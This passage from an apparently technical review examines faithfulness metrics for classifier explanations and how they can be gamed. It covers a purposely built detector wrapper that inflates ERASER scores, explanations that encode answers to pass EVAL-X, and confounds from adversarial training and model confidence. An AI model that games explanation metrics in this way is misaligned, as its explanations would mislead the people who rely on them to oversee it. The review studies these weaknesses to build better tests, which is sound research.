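| BoolQ, random | 0.01, 0.65 | −0.06, 0.12 | −0.05, 0.77 |

The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, stayed at 92.4 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ. Random highlights contain no information about the classifier, but with the wrapper they had higher comprehensiveness than any method had without it.

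The BoolQ results for LIME closely match the derivation. The detector was right 99.8 per cent of the time, and the scores add up to the maximum of 1. For attention, the detector was right 91.8 per cent of the time, and the scores add up to only 0.75. On Movies, the classifier's original confidence was above 0.99, which left almost no room to improve sufficiency.

Wrapping also reversed the comprehensiveness ranking of the three attribution methods on Movies, moving LIME from best to worst and attention from worst to best. Each method has its own detector, so the wrapped scores come from different models and mostly reflect how the detectors behave.

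### Duplicated rows in the published tables

The random rows for Movies and BoolQ match in every score in both the published paper and Hsia and colleagues' 2023 preprint. The Movies row is probably the wrong one. A chart in the paper shows the classifier's average confidence on Movies for the kept words and for the remaining words. The first minus the second should equal the sum of the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, and it does for attention, Integrated Gradients and LIME. For random words, the chart gives 0.648 − 0.948 = −0.30, but the scores in the table sum to −0.05. On the chart's figures, random highlights on Movies would have started with a comprehensiveness of about 0.05 and a sufficiency of about −0.35.

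The attention and gradient scores for two other datasets, Evidence Inference and FEVER, are also identical, almost certainly because of another copying error. The chart and the table also differ for the wrapped Movies models. The chart implies sums of 0.97 or more, while the table gives 0.74 to 0.82.

These errors affect some details but not the main result. Hsia and colleagues report an average sufficiency gain of 0.05 on Movies, but nearly all of it comes from the suspect random row. The other three changes are 0.02, −0.01 and 0.01. Their observation about random highlights holds without that row. On BoolQ, wrapped random highlights score 0.65, compared with 0.09 for the best unwrapped method. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset with no duplicated rows, wrapping raises their score from 0.10 to 0.75, compared with 0.31 for the best unwrapped method.

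The wrapper does change a few predictions, because its detectors recognized original texts 99 per cent of the time on average, so "without changing predictions" is also slightly too strong. F1 fell from 71.4 to 70.3 on MultiRC with attention, and from 90.7 to 89.2 on FEVER with gradients. The claim that explanations stay the same is safest for attention, which needs only the intact text. Integrated Gradients and LIME also run the model on altered inputs, so recomputing them on a wrapped model could trigger the detector and produce a different ranking.

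### Why sufficiency does not block the exploit

Requiring good sufficiency does catch a uniformly fragile model, such as the toy model that outputs 0 after any deletion, because the fragility worsens its sufficiency score as much as it improves its comprehensiveness score.

That check assumes that the model reacts in much the same way to both kinds of damage, but the wrapper doesn't. One cut text contains a tenth of the original tokens and the other contains nine tenths, so a trained detector can usually distinguish them. The wrapper can then give high confidence for the first and very low confidence for the second. This is still fragility to deletion, but it depends on which part of the text is missing. On intact texts, the classifier's ranking of features, its reliance on them and its confidence all stay the same.

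A random-deletion baseline might expose the wrapper, depending on what the detector has learned. The wrapped random scores in the table don't show whether it would, because they come from detectors trained on random highlights. To find out, one would have to delete random words from the input to a model wrapped for attention. If that model's detector reacted to any missing tenth of the text, random deletion would score about as well as attention, which would reveal the problem. If it reacted only to the loss of high-attention words, the baseline would stay low and the inflated attention score would look genuine.

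### What the exploit proves

The wrapper shows that a model can score well on both ERASER metrics because of how it behaves only on damaged inputs, which its users may never encounter. High scores therefore don't guarantee that an explanation is faithful to how the model handles real texts. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) formalizes a similar idea for language models' explanations of their own predictions. It calls a metric gameable if some model can score well even though the features its explanations mention are statistically unrelated to the features that affect its predictions. The paper proves that one such metric is fully gameable, because an explanation that always mentions the altered feature gets a perfect score.

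Neither result shows that ordinary training produces such a model. Hsia and colleagues had to create the cut texts, label them by type and train a detector on them. A standard classifier is trained only on intact texts, and its training objective does not reward treating the two kinds of cut text differently. The wrapper is therefore weak evidence that existing high-scoring models score well because of this mechanism. The exploit matters more if developers optimize the score directly, because training would then reward it. It also requires recognizable cuts, and Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail for explanation methods whose cut texts look natural.

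### EVAL-X and the encoding of answers

In a related setting, training produced an exploit that nobody had designed. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied systems in which a selector chooses some features and a predictor classifies the input from those features alone. They trained one such system, L2X, on images of handwritten digits and allowed it a single pixel per image. It classified 96.0 per cent of the images correctly. One pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit that well. The selector was classifying the digit itself and encoding the answer for the predictor in the position of the pixel it chose.

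EVAL-X, their test for such encoding, uses a separate evaluator model trained on the true labels and on inputs in which each feature is hidden with a probability of one half. Because the hiding is random, the evaluator learns what the visible features reveal about the label but cannot learn the selector's code. Given L2X's chosen pixels, the evaluator was right only 11.4 per cent of the time, close to chance for ten digits. For REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own method, which trains the predictor separately from the selector, accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 86.7 per cent.

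The ERASER wrapper cannot influence EVAL-X, which never runs the explained model on damaged inputs. Hsia and colleagues instead took the classifier's predicted label and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. They treat this encoding as detected if the evaluator's accuracy falls more than 10 per cent below the classifier's, which was 92.5 per cent on Movies. With one highlighted word, the evaluator's accuracy was 61.5 per cent, so the encoding would have been detected. With ten words it was 83.7 per cent and with 100 it was 92.4 per cent, both within the threshold. Anyone with access to the evaluator can do better by searching the text for one word that makes it predict the desired label.

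In partial defence of EVAL-X, it was meant to measure evidence for the label, and words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive. But these explanations use nothing from the classifier except its answer, so a good EVAL-X score doesn't establish that they are faithful to the classifier.

In response, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) formally defined encoding in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Under their definition, an explanation encodes if the choice of features carries information about the label beyond the values of those features. They proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. This seems to contradict Hsia and colleagues, but the two papers define encoding differently and use different scores. Hsia and colleagues used accuracy and a related ranking measure, whereas the proof uses the average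 log probability given to the correct label.

Puli and colleagues show why the choice of score matters with an example that uses three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label has a 90 per cent chance of matching a; if c is tails, it has the same chance of matching b. An explanation reveals a when c is heads and b when c is tails, but never reveals c. An evaluator given only a assigns a probability of 0.7 to the label that matches it, because a is the relevant coin only half the time when c is unknown. Its best guess is still right 90 per cent of the time, as often as if it had been given all three coins. This encoding explanation is therefore optimal when scored by accuracy, but its log-probability score is −0.44, worse than the −0.33 for an explanation that also reveals c.

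The protection disappears if the explanation may contain only one coin. The encoding explanation then scores −0.44, higher than the −0.61 for always revealing a. This is a serious limitation because short explanations are usually the goal. Puli and colleagues propose an alternative, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for any information that the choice of features carries. They prove that, with a large enough penalty, STRIPE-X ranks a non-encoding explanation above an encoding one.

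### Whether better metrics are possible

Hsia and colleagues conclude that the ERASER and EVAL-X metrics are unsuitable as benchmarks. They argue that people will try to optimize a benchmark, so optimizing it within the rules should produce real progress, as efforts to reduce errors on the image dataset ImageNet did. They do not rule out a better measure, and they cite as a precedent differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data that researchers settled on after proposing and criticizing many other definitions. Their conclusion is persuasive for public leaderboards, where people compete on the score, but less decisive when a researcher uses the metrics to diagnose a model that nobody has optimized for them.

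One possible fix is to require that the model be trained on masked inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions such as masking and the model was trained on, or regularized for, the masked states used in the test. But the wrapper could meet both conditions on a literal reading, because its detector trains on the same cut texts that the evaluator uses. The definition would also have to specify what the model should learn to output for those texts.

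Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, evaluate explanations written in ordinary language. They prove that an explanation's sufficiency can change with the distribution of inputs, so an evaluator has to specify the distribution. Their metric uses alternative inputs that the language model generates to fit the explanation, rather than the original input with words cut out. If those inputs resemble natural text, a detector trained to recognize fragments would be much less useful for raising the score.

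## Adversarial training of text classifiers

Someone had to build the ERASER wrapper on purpose, but ordinary training, including adversarial training, can also raise erasure scores as a side effect. In adversarial training, a program makes small changes to training texts, such as swapping words for synonyms, until the classifier mislabels them. The developer then trains the classifier on the altered texts with their original labels, so that it learns to resist such changes. Some researchers report that this also makes explanations more faithful, citing mainly a rise in erasure scores.

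### A higher AOPC after training

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, introduced an attack, A2T, that is fast enough to run repeatedly during training. It replaces a text's most influential words with near-synonyms and rejects any replacement that changes the meaning too much. A variant, A2T-MLM, takes its replacements from a BERT model that predicts missing words, which gives more fluent text but preserves the meaning less reliably. They applied both attacks to BERT and to RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved training recipe.

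They then used LIME to explain 1,000 test texts from each of three review datasets, removed up to ten of the top-ranked words and calculated AOPC. The table gives the AOPC scores, apparently in percentage points. The last two rows are controls, in which the extra training texts were paraphrases instead of attacks.

| Training | BERT, IMDB | BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | BERT, Yelp | RoBERTa, IMDB | RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa, Yelp |
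|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| A2T | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |
| A2T-MLM | 9.12 | 32.17 | 11.14 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −1.13 |
| SSMBA paraphrases | 7.21 | 32.21 | 10.94 | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.43 |
| Back-translation | 6.02 | 0.39 | 11.10 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −1.06 |

A2T raised AOPC in all six comparisons, and Yoo and Qi conclude that it can improve interpretability. The gain was three points for BERT on IMDB and less than one point in the other five comparisons. Yoo and Qi trained each model three times, but the table doesn't show the spread between runs, so some of the smaller gains could be noise.

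Changes in AOPC matched changes in accuracy more closely than changes in robustness. A2T-MLM, like A2T, made the models harder to fool with either of the paper's two attacks, yet it lowered AOPC in five of the six comparisons. A2T slightly raised accuracy on all three datasets for both models, and A2T-MLM lowered it every time. AOPC and accuracy therefore moved in the same direction in eleven of twelve cases, as they had in Samek and colleagues' image network.

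Adversarial training could plausibly make LIME's explanations more faithful. If it makes the classifier's responses to altered texts smoother, LIME's simple model should fit them better. But Yoo and Qi don't report a random-order score, sufficiency or average confidence, so their AOPC gains could equally come from a model that relies on fewer words, reacts more to any missing word or starts out more confident. The paraphrase controls rule out only the possibility that any extra training text would have had the same effect.

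### The gap between BERT and RoBERTa

RoBERTa's scores are close to zero throughout and negative on Yelp, which means that removing the supposedly important words made the model more confident on average. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT.

The numbers look doubtful. Rotten Tomatoes texts are mostly single sentences of about twenty words. RoBERTa classified 87.5 per cent of them correctly, so it is hard to believe that deleting up to ten important words lowered its confidence by an average of only 0.01 points. The BERT model trained with back-translation scored 0.39 on the same dataset, where every other BERT model scored above 32, although its accuracy was as good as theirs. A fault in the ranking or deletion step seems more likely than an accurate classifier whose confidence barely changes when half the words are deleted. Yoo and Qi do not discuss either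 result.

Other measurements don't show RoBERTa ignoring its important words. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) measured decision-flip fractions in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, replacing each erased token with an "unknown word" token. The table gives the averages as percentages, and lower is better. KernelSHAP is an attribution method that estimates Shapley values by dropping groups of tokens.

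| Dataset | KernelSHAP, BERT and RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, BERT and RoBERTa | Random order, BERT and RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial headlines | 60, 54 | 68, 62 | 72, 71 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 22, 25 | 38, 48 | 61, 67 |
| IMDB | 10, 19 | 39, 47 | 58, 58 |
| Bios (professions) | 15, 15 | 24, 20 | 51, 51 |

BERT scores better on the two film-review datasets, while RoBERTa scores better on the financial headlines. On Bios, RoBERTa either ties with BERT or scores better. If RoBERTa were inherently harder to explain, we would expect BERT to lead more consistently across tasks.

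On SST-2, removing tokens in random order also flips BERT's predictions sooner than RoBERTa's (61 against 67 per cent), so fragility may explain part of BERT's advantage. On IMDB the two models' random-order scores are equal, so general fragility is unlikely to explain BERT's lead. BERT may depend on fewer words there, or the attribution methods may rank its words more accurately.

### When a low score means robustness

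In *Robust Infidelity* (2023), Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz questioned both of Yoo and Qi's conclusions. They used public BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of attacked texts. They ranked tokens by Integrated Gradients and, like Zafar and colleagues, masked them with the unknown-word token.

Their fidelity score is one minus the average decision-flip fraction, expressed as a percentage, so a higher score counts as more faithful. If the prediction never changes, the fraction is set to 1, so the text adds nothing to the score, however good its explanation.

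One example is a phrase from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowers the positive probability from 99.1 to 71.7 per cent, which suggests that the explanation found words that mattered. But masking more of the words brings the probability back up to 94.8 per cent. The prediction never flips, so this text contributes zero. Deleting the words instead of masking them never lowers the probability below 88 per cent, so some of the drop under masking came from the masks and not from the missing words.

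The table gives results for the eight original classifiers. The last column is the percentage of texts on which no amount of masking changed the answer.

| Dataset | F1, BERT and RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT and RoBERTa | Never changed, BERT and RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.0, 92.0 | 49.1, 45.5 | 35.0, 35.5 |
| Climate-change tweets | 65.0, 74.6 | 67.8, 72.2 | 5.5, 14.0 |
| Wikipedia toxic comments | 90.3, 90.7 | 30.4, 11.8 | 9.0, 86.0 |
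| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 83.6, 83.0 | 10.3, 5.0 | 88.0, 94.0 |

On Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa are almost equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. Crothers and colleagues argue that RoBERTa's low score may reflect a strength. About 91 per cent of these comments are harmless, and because a harmless comment contains no abuse, there may be no particular words whose removal should change its label. (Deleting "not" from "you are not an idiot" would make it toxic, but such comments are rare.) A classifier that still labels a harmless comment harmless after words are deleted is behaving correctly, but it gets a lower fidelity score.

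The penalty is severe even for a perfect classifier, one that drops the "toxic" label as soon as the insult disappears and never calls a masked harmless comment toxic. Only the toxic comments, about 9 per cent of the total, can add to its score, so its fidelity cannot exceed about 9. RoBERTa's 11.8 is close to this limit. BERT could score 30.4 only if it labelled many harmless comments toxic after masking.

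The last column of the table supports this reading. BERT changed its answer on 91 per cent of comments. Even if these included every toxic comment, it must have relabelled about nine in ten harmless ones as toxic, assuming that the sample of 200 comments had the usual class balance. On average, BERT's answers changed only after about two thirds of the tokens had been masked, so it was reacting to mostly masked text. RoBERTa changed its answer on only 14 per cent of comments, but on those it did so after only about 16 per cent of the tokens had been masked, as one would expect if most were toxic comments in which an insult had been masked. BERT's higher score on this dataset therefore seems to reflect deletion fragility.

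Crothers and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of masked and intact texts. The representations moved further from the original dataset's average as masking increased. On SST-2, where their texts averaged 12 tokens, masking two tokens moved many texts outside the region that the original data occupied. On Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa's representations moved less than BERT's, which fits its steadier predictions. This correlation does not prove that unfamiliar representations caused the changes in prediction.

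Crothers and colleagues compare erasure to an adversarial attack. BERT classified a headline about a "recall vote" in Venezuela as world news, but switched to business when "vote" was either replaced with "election" or masked. Such a change lowers the model's score in a robustness test but raises its faithfulness score in an erasure test. They would therefore rename the property that erasure tests measure "sensitivity to iterative masking". They still consider the scores useful for comparing explanations of the same model.

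### Thirty-two adversarially trained models

Crothers and colleagues tested whether adversarial training raises fidelity in general by training 32 models, one for each combination of the two architectures, four datasets and four attacks. Each training set was half original text and half attacked text. The table compares fidelity on clean text before and after this training, with the range over the four attacks.

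| Dataset | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49.1 | 45.4 to 49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0 to 49.2 |
| Climate-change tweets | 67.8 | 65.8 to 69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8 to 72.4 |
| Wikipedia toxic comments | 30.4 | 41.2 to 64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0 to 61.3 |
| Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1 to 80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3 to 86.9 |

The paper concludes that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity. That is true across the four datasets, but the table shows that fidelity rose in all 16 models trained on toxicity data, by between 11 and 82 points. In the other 16 models, it changed by less than four points, rising in seven and falling in nine.

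Better explanations cannot account for most of the rise on toxicity data. About 8 per cent of Civil Comments are toxic, so by the same arithmetic a sensible classifier would score no more than about 8. The original models scored 10.3 and 5.0, near that level. The retrained models scored 32 to 87, so they must have relabelled many harmless comments as toxic when some of the words were masked.

The training data may explain this. Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments in their toxicity datasets, because people are more likely to disguise abuse than to make an innocent comment look abusive. The attacked half of each training set was therefore entirely toxic. If the other half kept its natural balance, the share of toxic comments rose from under 10 per cent to about 55 per cent. The models may have become more likely to answer "toxic" in general, or they may have learned that garbled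 text is usually toxic, which could also affect their predictions on masked text because it is garbled too.

Scores on attacked comments fit this explanation for some models but not all. RoBERTa trained against HotFlip, an attack that changes individual characters, had a fidelity of 86.9 on clean Civil Comments and 1.0 on attacked ones. A model that calls any damaged text toxic would produce this contrast, because its predictions would flip quickly on clean comments, which are mostly harmless, but not on attacked comments, which are already toxic. The other three RoBERTa models and one BERT model also scored higher on clean comments, but the other three BERT models scored higher on attacked ones. Crothers and colleagues do not divide the flips by class or report the retrained models' accuracy, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

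The lack of change on SST-2 has its own weakness, because only 51 per cent of the attacked SST-2 texts that Asthana and colleagues asked people to rate had kept their original sentiment. One attack turned "the acting is amateurish" into "the acting is enthusiastic". Training a model to call the second sentence negative teaches it a mistake. Yoo and Qi put stricter limits on their attacks to avoid this problem, and the two papers used different attribution methods and metrics, so the SST-2 results do not directly contradict Yoo and Qi's gains.

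Crothers and colleagues also found that in models without adversarial training, fidelity was usually much higher on successfully attacked texts than on clean ones. For BERT on SST-2, it rose from 49.1 to between 69.0 and 87.9. An attack often depends on a few altered words, so masking them undoes the attack and the model returns to its earlier answer. The high score then reflects the model's reliance on those few words, which the explanation has correctly identified.

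### REGEX and its ablations

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, make the most direct case that robustness improves faithfulness. Their method, REGEX, adds three components to the ordinary training of a BERT classifier:

- Gradient regularization penalizes the model if a small change in the input would sharply change its loss.
- Virtual adversarial training looks for the small shift in the numerical representation of the words that changes the output most, then penalizes that change. Unlike A2T, it creates no new texts.
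- Explanation guidance masks the 15 per cent of tokens that Integrated Gradients ranks lowest. It then trains the model's attention to match the Integrated Gradients scores, on both the original and the masked text.

Li and colleagues measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, reversing sufficiency so that higher is better for both, and rescaled both by the model's response to an empty input. They also scored a random ranking on every model, which neither Yoo and Qi nor Crothers and colleagues did. The table gives some of their results before and after REGEX. DeepLift is an attribution method that compares a network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a reference input.

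| Dataset and score | Random | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, comprehensiveness | 0.19, 0.22 | 0.26, 0.43 | 0.25, 0.52 |
| IMDB, comprehensiveness | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.24, 0.32 | 0.25, 0.62 |
| Yelp, comprehensiveness | 0.12, 0.10 | 0.16, 0.23 | 0.16, 0.63 |
| Amazon instruments, comprehensiveness | 0.26, 0.16 | 0.29, 0.19 | 0.29, 0.56 |
| SST, sufficiency | 0.38, 0.30 | 0.41, 0.49 | 0.42, 0.71 |
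| IMDB, sufficiency | 0.32, 0.34 | 0.36, 0.53 | 0.36, 0.80 |
| Yelp, sufficiency | 0.23, 0.35 | 0.25, 0.53 | 0.29, 0.82 |
| Amazon instruments, sufficiency | 0.16, 0.52 | 0.17, 0.58 | 0.21, 0.82 |

On SST, IMDB and Yelp, comprehensiveness more than doubled for DeepLift but hardly changed for the random baseline. A general increase in fragility would have raised both. DeepLift's sufficiency also improved, whereas fragility would tend to worsen it.

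The results on Amazon reviews of musical instruments show why the random column is needed. The comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.29 to 0.19, but the random score fell by the same amount, leaving the margin at 0.03. The drop came from the model becoming less sensitive to missing words in general, rather than from worse explanations. Most of the rise in sufficiency for Integrated Gradients also reflects a general change in the model, since random fragments improved from 0.16 to 0.52.

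Li and colleagues then removed components one at a time to see which were responsible. They did this only on SST.

| Components in training | Comprehensiveness, random and DeepLift | Sufficiency, random and DeepLift |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.19, 0.25 | 0.38, 0.42 |
| Guidance only | 0.12, 0.17 | 0.38, 0.42 |
| Guidance and gradient regularization | 0.14, 0.19 | 0.27, 0.31 |
| Guidance and virtual adversarial training | 0.19, 0.28 | 0.23, 0.32 |
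| Both robustness methods, no guidance | 0.16, 0.44 | 0.32, 0.64 |
| All three (REGEX) | 0.22, 0.52 | 0.30, 0.71 |

The two robustness methods together account for most of REGEX's gain. Without guidance, they raise DeepLift's margin over random comprehensiveness from 0.06 to 0.28, compared with 0.30 for full REGEX. With guidance alone, the margin is 0.05.

These ablations, run on one dataset, isolate the combined effect of the two robustness methods but not the effect of adversarial training, because Li and colleagues never tested either method alone without guidance. When they added just one of the methods to guidance, DeepLift's sufficiency was lower than when they added neither. They suggest that the two methods interact, but also mention random variation and the unfamiliarity of erased inputs as possible explanations. Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison, since the model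 without guidance had an average F1 of 85.2, compared with about 90 for ordinary training and for REGEX.

The ablations also do not show that robustness itself caused the improvement. On IMDB, attacks succeeded 11.7 per cent of the time against the ordinary model and 3.2 per cent against full REGEX, but Li and colleagues report no attacks on the partial versions. Both robustness methods make the model's output change more smoothly as its input changes. This smoothness could directly improve gradient-based rankings, whether or not it also stops attacks.

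Li and colleagues also used a test that avoids running the explained model on damaged text. They trained new classifiers on only the words that each explanation selected, as Chrysostomou and Aletras had done. With DeepLift, F1 rose from 84.4 to 87.3 on SST, from 93.6 to 97.1 on Yelp and from 87.2 to 87.6 on IMDB. These gains support the view that the selected words became more informative, but they are modest compared with the gains in erasure scores, particularly on IMDB, where DeepLift's comprehensiveness had risen from 0.25 to 0.62. Words can also be informative about the correct label even if the original model did not use them.

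### Variation between training runs

Part of the difference between two models may come from chance. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers with the same architecture, data and pretrained language model, varying only the random starting values of the final classification layers. The two models in a pair agreed on 88 to 98 per cent of predictions. For texts on which the models agreed, Zafar and colleagues compared the quarter of tokens that each model's explanation ranked highest. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either, so identical sets score 100 per cent and random ones about 14 per cent. The average overlap ranged from 35 to 82 per cent, depending on the model, dataset and attribution method.

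Zafar and colleagues found that near-identical models can have different explanations, but they did not report erasure scores for the second model in each pair. Their work therefore doesn't quite show that such models can have very different faithfulness scores, which is what Crothers and colleagues cite it for. The explanations could differ because the models use different words, because the method is unreliable, or because a text contains several equally good pieces of evidence. Still, when explanations vary this much, comparing one model of each kind provides weak evidence about a training method.

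Zafar and colleagues also scored classifiers whose final layers were untrained and had random values. On Bios, which has 28 professions as classes, the untrained BERT model had an accuracy of 3 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the trained one. Masking tokens in the order given by KernelSHAP changed the untrained model's prediction after only 9 per cent of tokens, compared with 15 per cent for the trained model. By this measure, the untrained model has the more faithful explanations. This is because its predictions are easier to change, even by masking tokens at random, which took 25 per cent of tokens for the untrained model and 51 per cent for the trained one. KernelSHAP still beat random order on the untrained model, but that is not in itself a fault, because an explanation can be faithful to a model that has learned nothing.

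REGEX made explanations more consistent between training runs. Li and colleagues trained four copies of the model from different starting values and compared their explanations, using attention weights scaled by gradients. The overlap between pairs was 33 to 44 per cent without REGEX and 41 to 56 per cent with it. This could mean that the explanations became more accurate, or that the model relied on a few obvious words, which would also tend to rank highest each time.

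### Comparing explanations on whole texts

Tests that don't delete text avoid the problem of brittleness. In *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, Chen and Ji (2022) compared the explanation for each original text with the explanation for its attacked version. They argue that if swapping in a synonym preserves the meaning, a robust model should give the same answer for the same reasons.

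Ordinary adversarial training did not reliably make a model's explanations for original and attacked texts more similar. It improved BERT's accuracy on attacked texts in all eight combinations of four datasets and two attacks, but made the explanations less similar in five of them. On a news dataset with synonym attacks, accuracy rose from 11.8 to 30.7 per cent, while the rank correlation between the explanations fell from 0.39 to 0.25. Chen and Ji's method, FLAT, raised the correlation to 0.45. It trains the model to give synonyms similar importance and to concentrate on a small set of important words. A model that relies on a small set of words might well do better on erasure metrics too, but Chen and Ji did not test this.

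*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) proposes a complementary test for attacks that succeed: if a small change to the text reverses the prediction, a faithful explanation should change too. The paper treats this as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because an explanation could change and still be wrong. Neither test supports a general claim that adversarial training improves explanations of text classifiers. In image classification, adversarial training often makes features easier for people to interpret, but *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that it can reduce explanation fidelity in other domains.

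### What each design can rule out

The designs differ in which alternatives to a better explanation they can exclude.

| Evidence | General deletion fragility | Concentrated reliance | Changed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and Qi, AOPC | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Crothers and colleagues, fidelity | Not excluded, and likely on toxicity data | Not excluded | Excluded if all scores change in proportion |
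| Li and colleagues, erasure scores with a random ranking | Unlikely on SST, IMDB and Yelp | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Li and colleagues, new classifiers trained on selected words | Excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Chen and Ji, similarity of explanations | Excluded | Not excluded | Mostly excluded |

Uniform changes in confidence leave fidelity unchanged, as they do any decision-flip score, while Li and colleagues' rescaling only partly corrects for them.

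None of the designs rules out concentrated reliance. Such reliance would produce the REGEX pattern on the sentiment datasets, with higher comprehensiveness, higher sufficiency and an unchanged random score, as it did in the concentrated toy model. Applying Edin and colleagues' normalized AOPC to REGEX and an equally accurate ordinary model, over several training runs, would help show whether the rankings themselves had improved.

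## Adversarially trained image classifiers

Crothers and colleagues suspected that erasure scores penalise robust text classifiers. Among image classifiers, adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones on Deletion but worse on Insertion. Much of the difference comes from how confident the networks are.

### Twelve ImageNet networks

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) compared 12 networks trained on ImageNet photographs. Ten were ordinary and "robust" versions of five architectures, with the robust versions trained only on adversarial images. The other two were trained with AdvProp, a method that uses both ordinary and adversarial images. For each architecture, the researchers tested explanations on 2,000 images that both the ordinary and robust versions classified correctly.

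Their nine attribution methods fall into three groups:

- Gradient-based methods (the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP) score each pixel using the network's gradients.
- CAM-based methods (CAM and Grad-CAM) combine the activity of a late layer into a coarse heatmap.
- Perturbation-based methods (LIME, RISE, Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation) alter parts of the image and record how the output changes.

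They scored the heatmaps on Deletion and Insertion, using grey for missing pixels, and on two localization metrics. The Pointing Game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a human-drawn box around the main object. Weakly supervised localization checks whether a box drawn around the heatmap's bright area overlaps the human-drawn box enough.

CAM does not work on two of the architectures, which leaves 43 combinations of architecture and attribution method. In all 43, the robust network had the better Deletion score and the ordinary network had the better Insertion score.

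The robust networks scored significantly better on localization only with gradient-based methods. For ResNet-50, the plain gradient's top pixel fell inside the box for 64.5 per cent of images with the ordinary network and 86.2 per cent with the robust one. With Grad-CAM, the figure was 92.0 per cent for both. Localization scores don't depend on confidence, but they are based on the assumption that a network recognizes an object by looking at the object. If a network recognized boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap would score badly.

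### How confidence changes the scores

Nourelahi and colleagues attribute the conflict between Deletion and Insertion to model confidence. On the test images, the ordinary ResNet-50 gave the correct class an average probability of 0.89, while the robust one gave it 0.56. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, also found lower confidence in a variety of adversarially trained networks, even on unaltered images.

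A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose a network starts with confidence c, and its confidence falls in a straight line to 0 as the evaluator removes pixels. After a fraction t of the pixels has gone, the probability is c(1 − t) and the drop is ct. The two areas are:

Deletion = area under the curve = c/2

AOPC = area between the curve and the starting level = c/2

For the two ResNet-50 confidence levels, the Deletion and AOPC areas are both 0.445 for the ordinary network and 0.28 for the robust one. Although the explanations don't differ, the robust network scores better on Deletion, where lower is better, and the ordinary network scores better on AOPC (averaged comprehensiveness), where higher is better. If confidence also rises in a straight line during Insertion, the Insertion area is c/2 too, and the ordinary network again scores better.

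This conflict arises whatever the shape of the curves, because the area under a curve and the area over it always add up to c. Removing the same pixels in the same steps therefore gives an AOPC of about c minus the Deletion score. The actual Deletion scores for ResNet-50 were 0.108 for the ordinary network and 0.057 for the robust one, so their AOPC scores would be about 0.78 and 0.50. The same reversal occurs for all five architectures. A researcher who reported AOPC from these experiments would have concluded that adversarial training makes explanations less faithful.

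The table gives each ordinary network's figure first and the robust network's second. The figures are averages over the eight attribution methods that work on every architecture. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, divide each score by the network's average confidence. This would give 0.5 for both networks in the straight-line example.

| Architecture | Confidence | Deletion | Insertion | Deletion ÷ confidence | Insertion ÷ confidence |
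|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.79, 0.41 | 0.074, 0.030 | 0.582, 0.333 | 0.09, 0.07 | 0.74, 0.81 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.78, 0.49 | 0.073, 0.051 | 0.632, 0.428 | 0.09, 0.10 | 0.81, 0.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.89, 0.56 | 0.108, 0.057 | 0.727, 0.496 | 0.12, 0.10 | 0.82, 0.89 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90, 0.66 | 0.135, 0.054 | 0.780, 0.579 | 0.15, 0.08 | 0.87, 0.88 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.87, 0.41 | 0.086, 0.034 | 0.611, 0.338 | 0.10, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.82 |

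Nourelahi and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between a network's average confidence and its average Deletion score, and 0.78 between the two for individual images. The pattern also holds within the two clusters of networks, so it doesn't come only from some other difference between the clusters. Among the five ordinary networks, ranking by confidence gives exactly the same order as ranking by Deletion score. Ranking by accuracy gives almost the same order, so the correlation alone can't separate the effect of confidence from that of accuracy.

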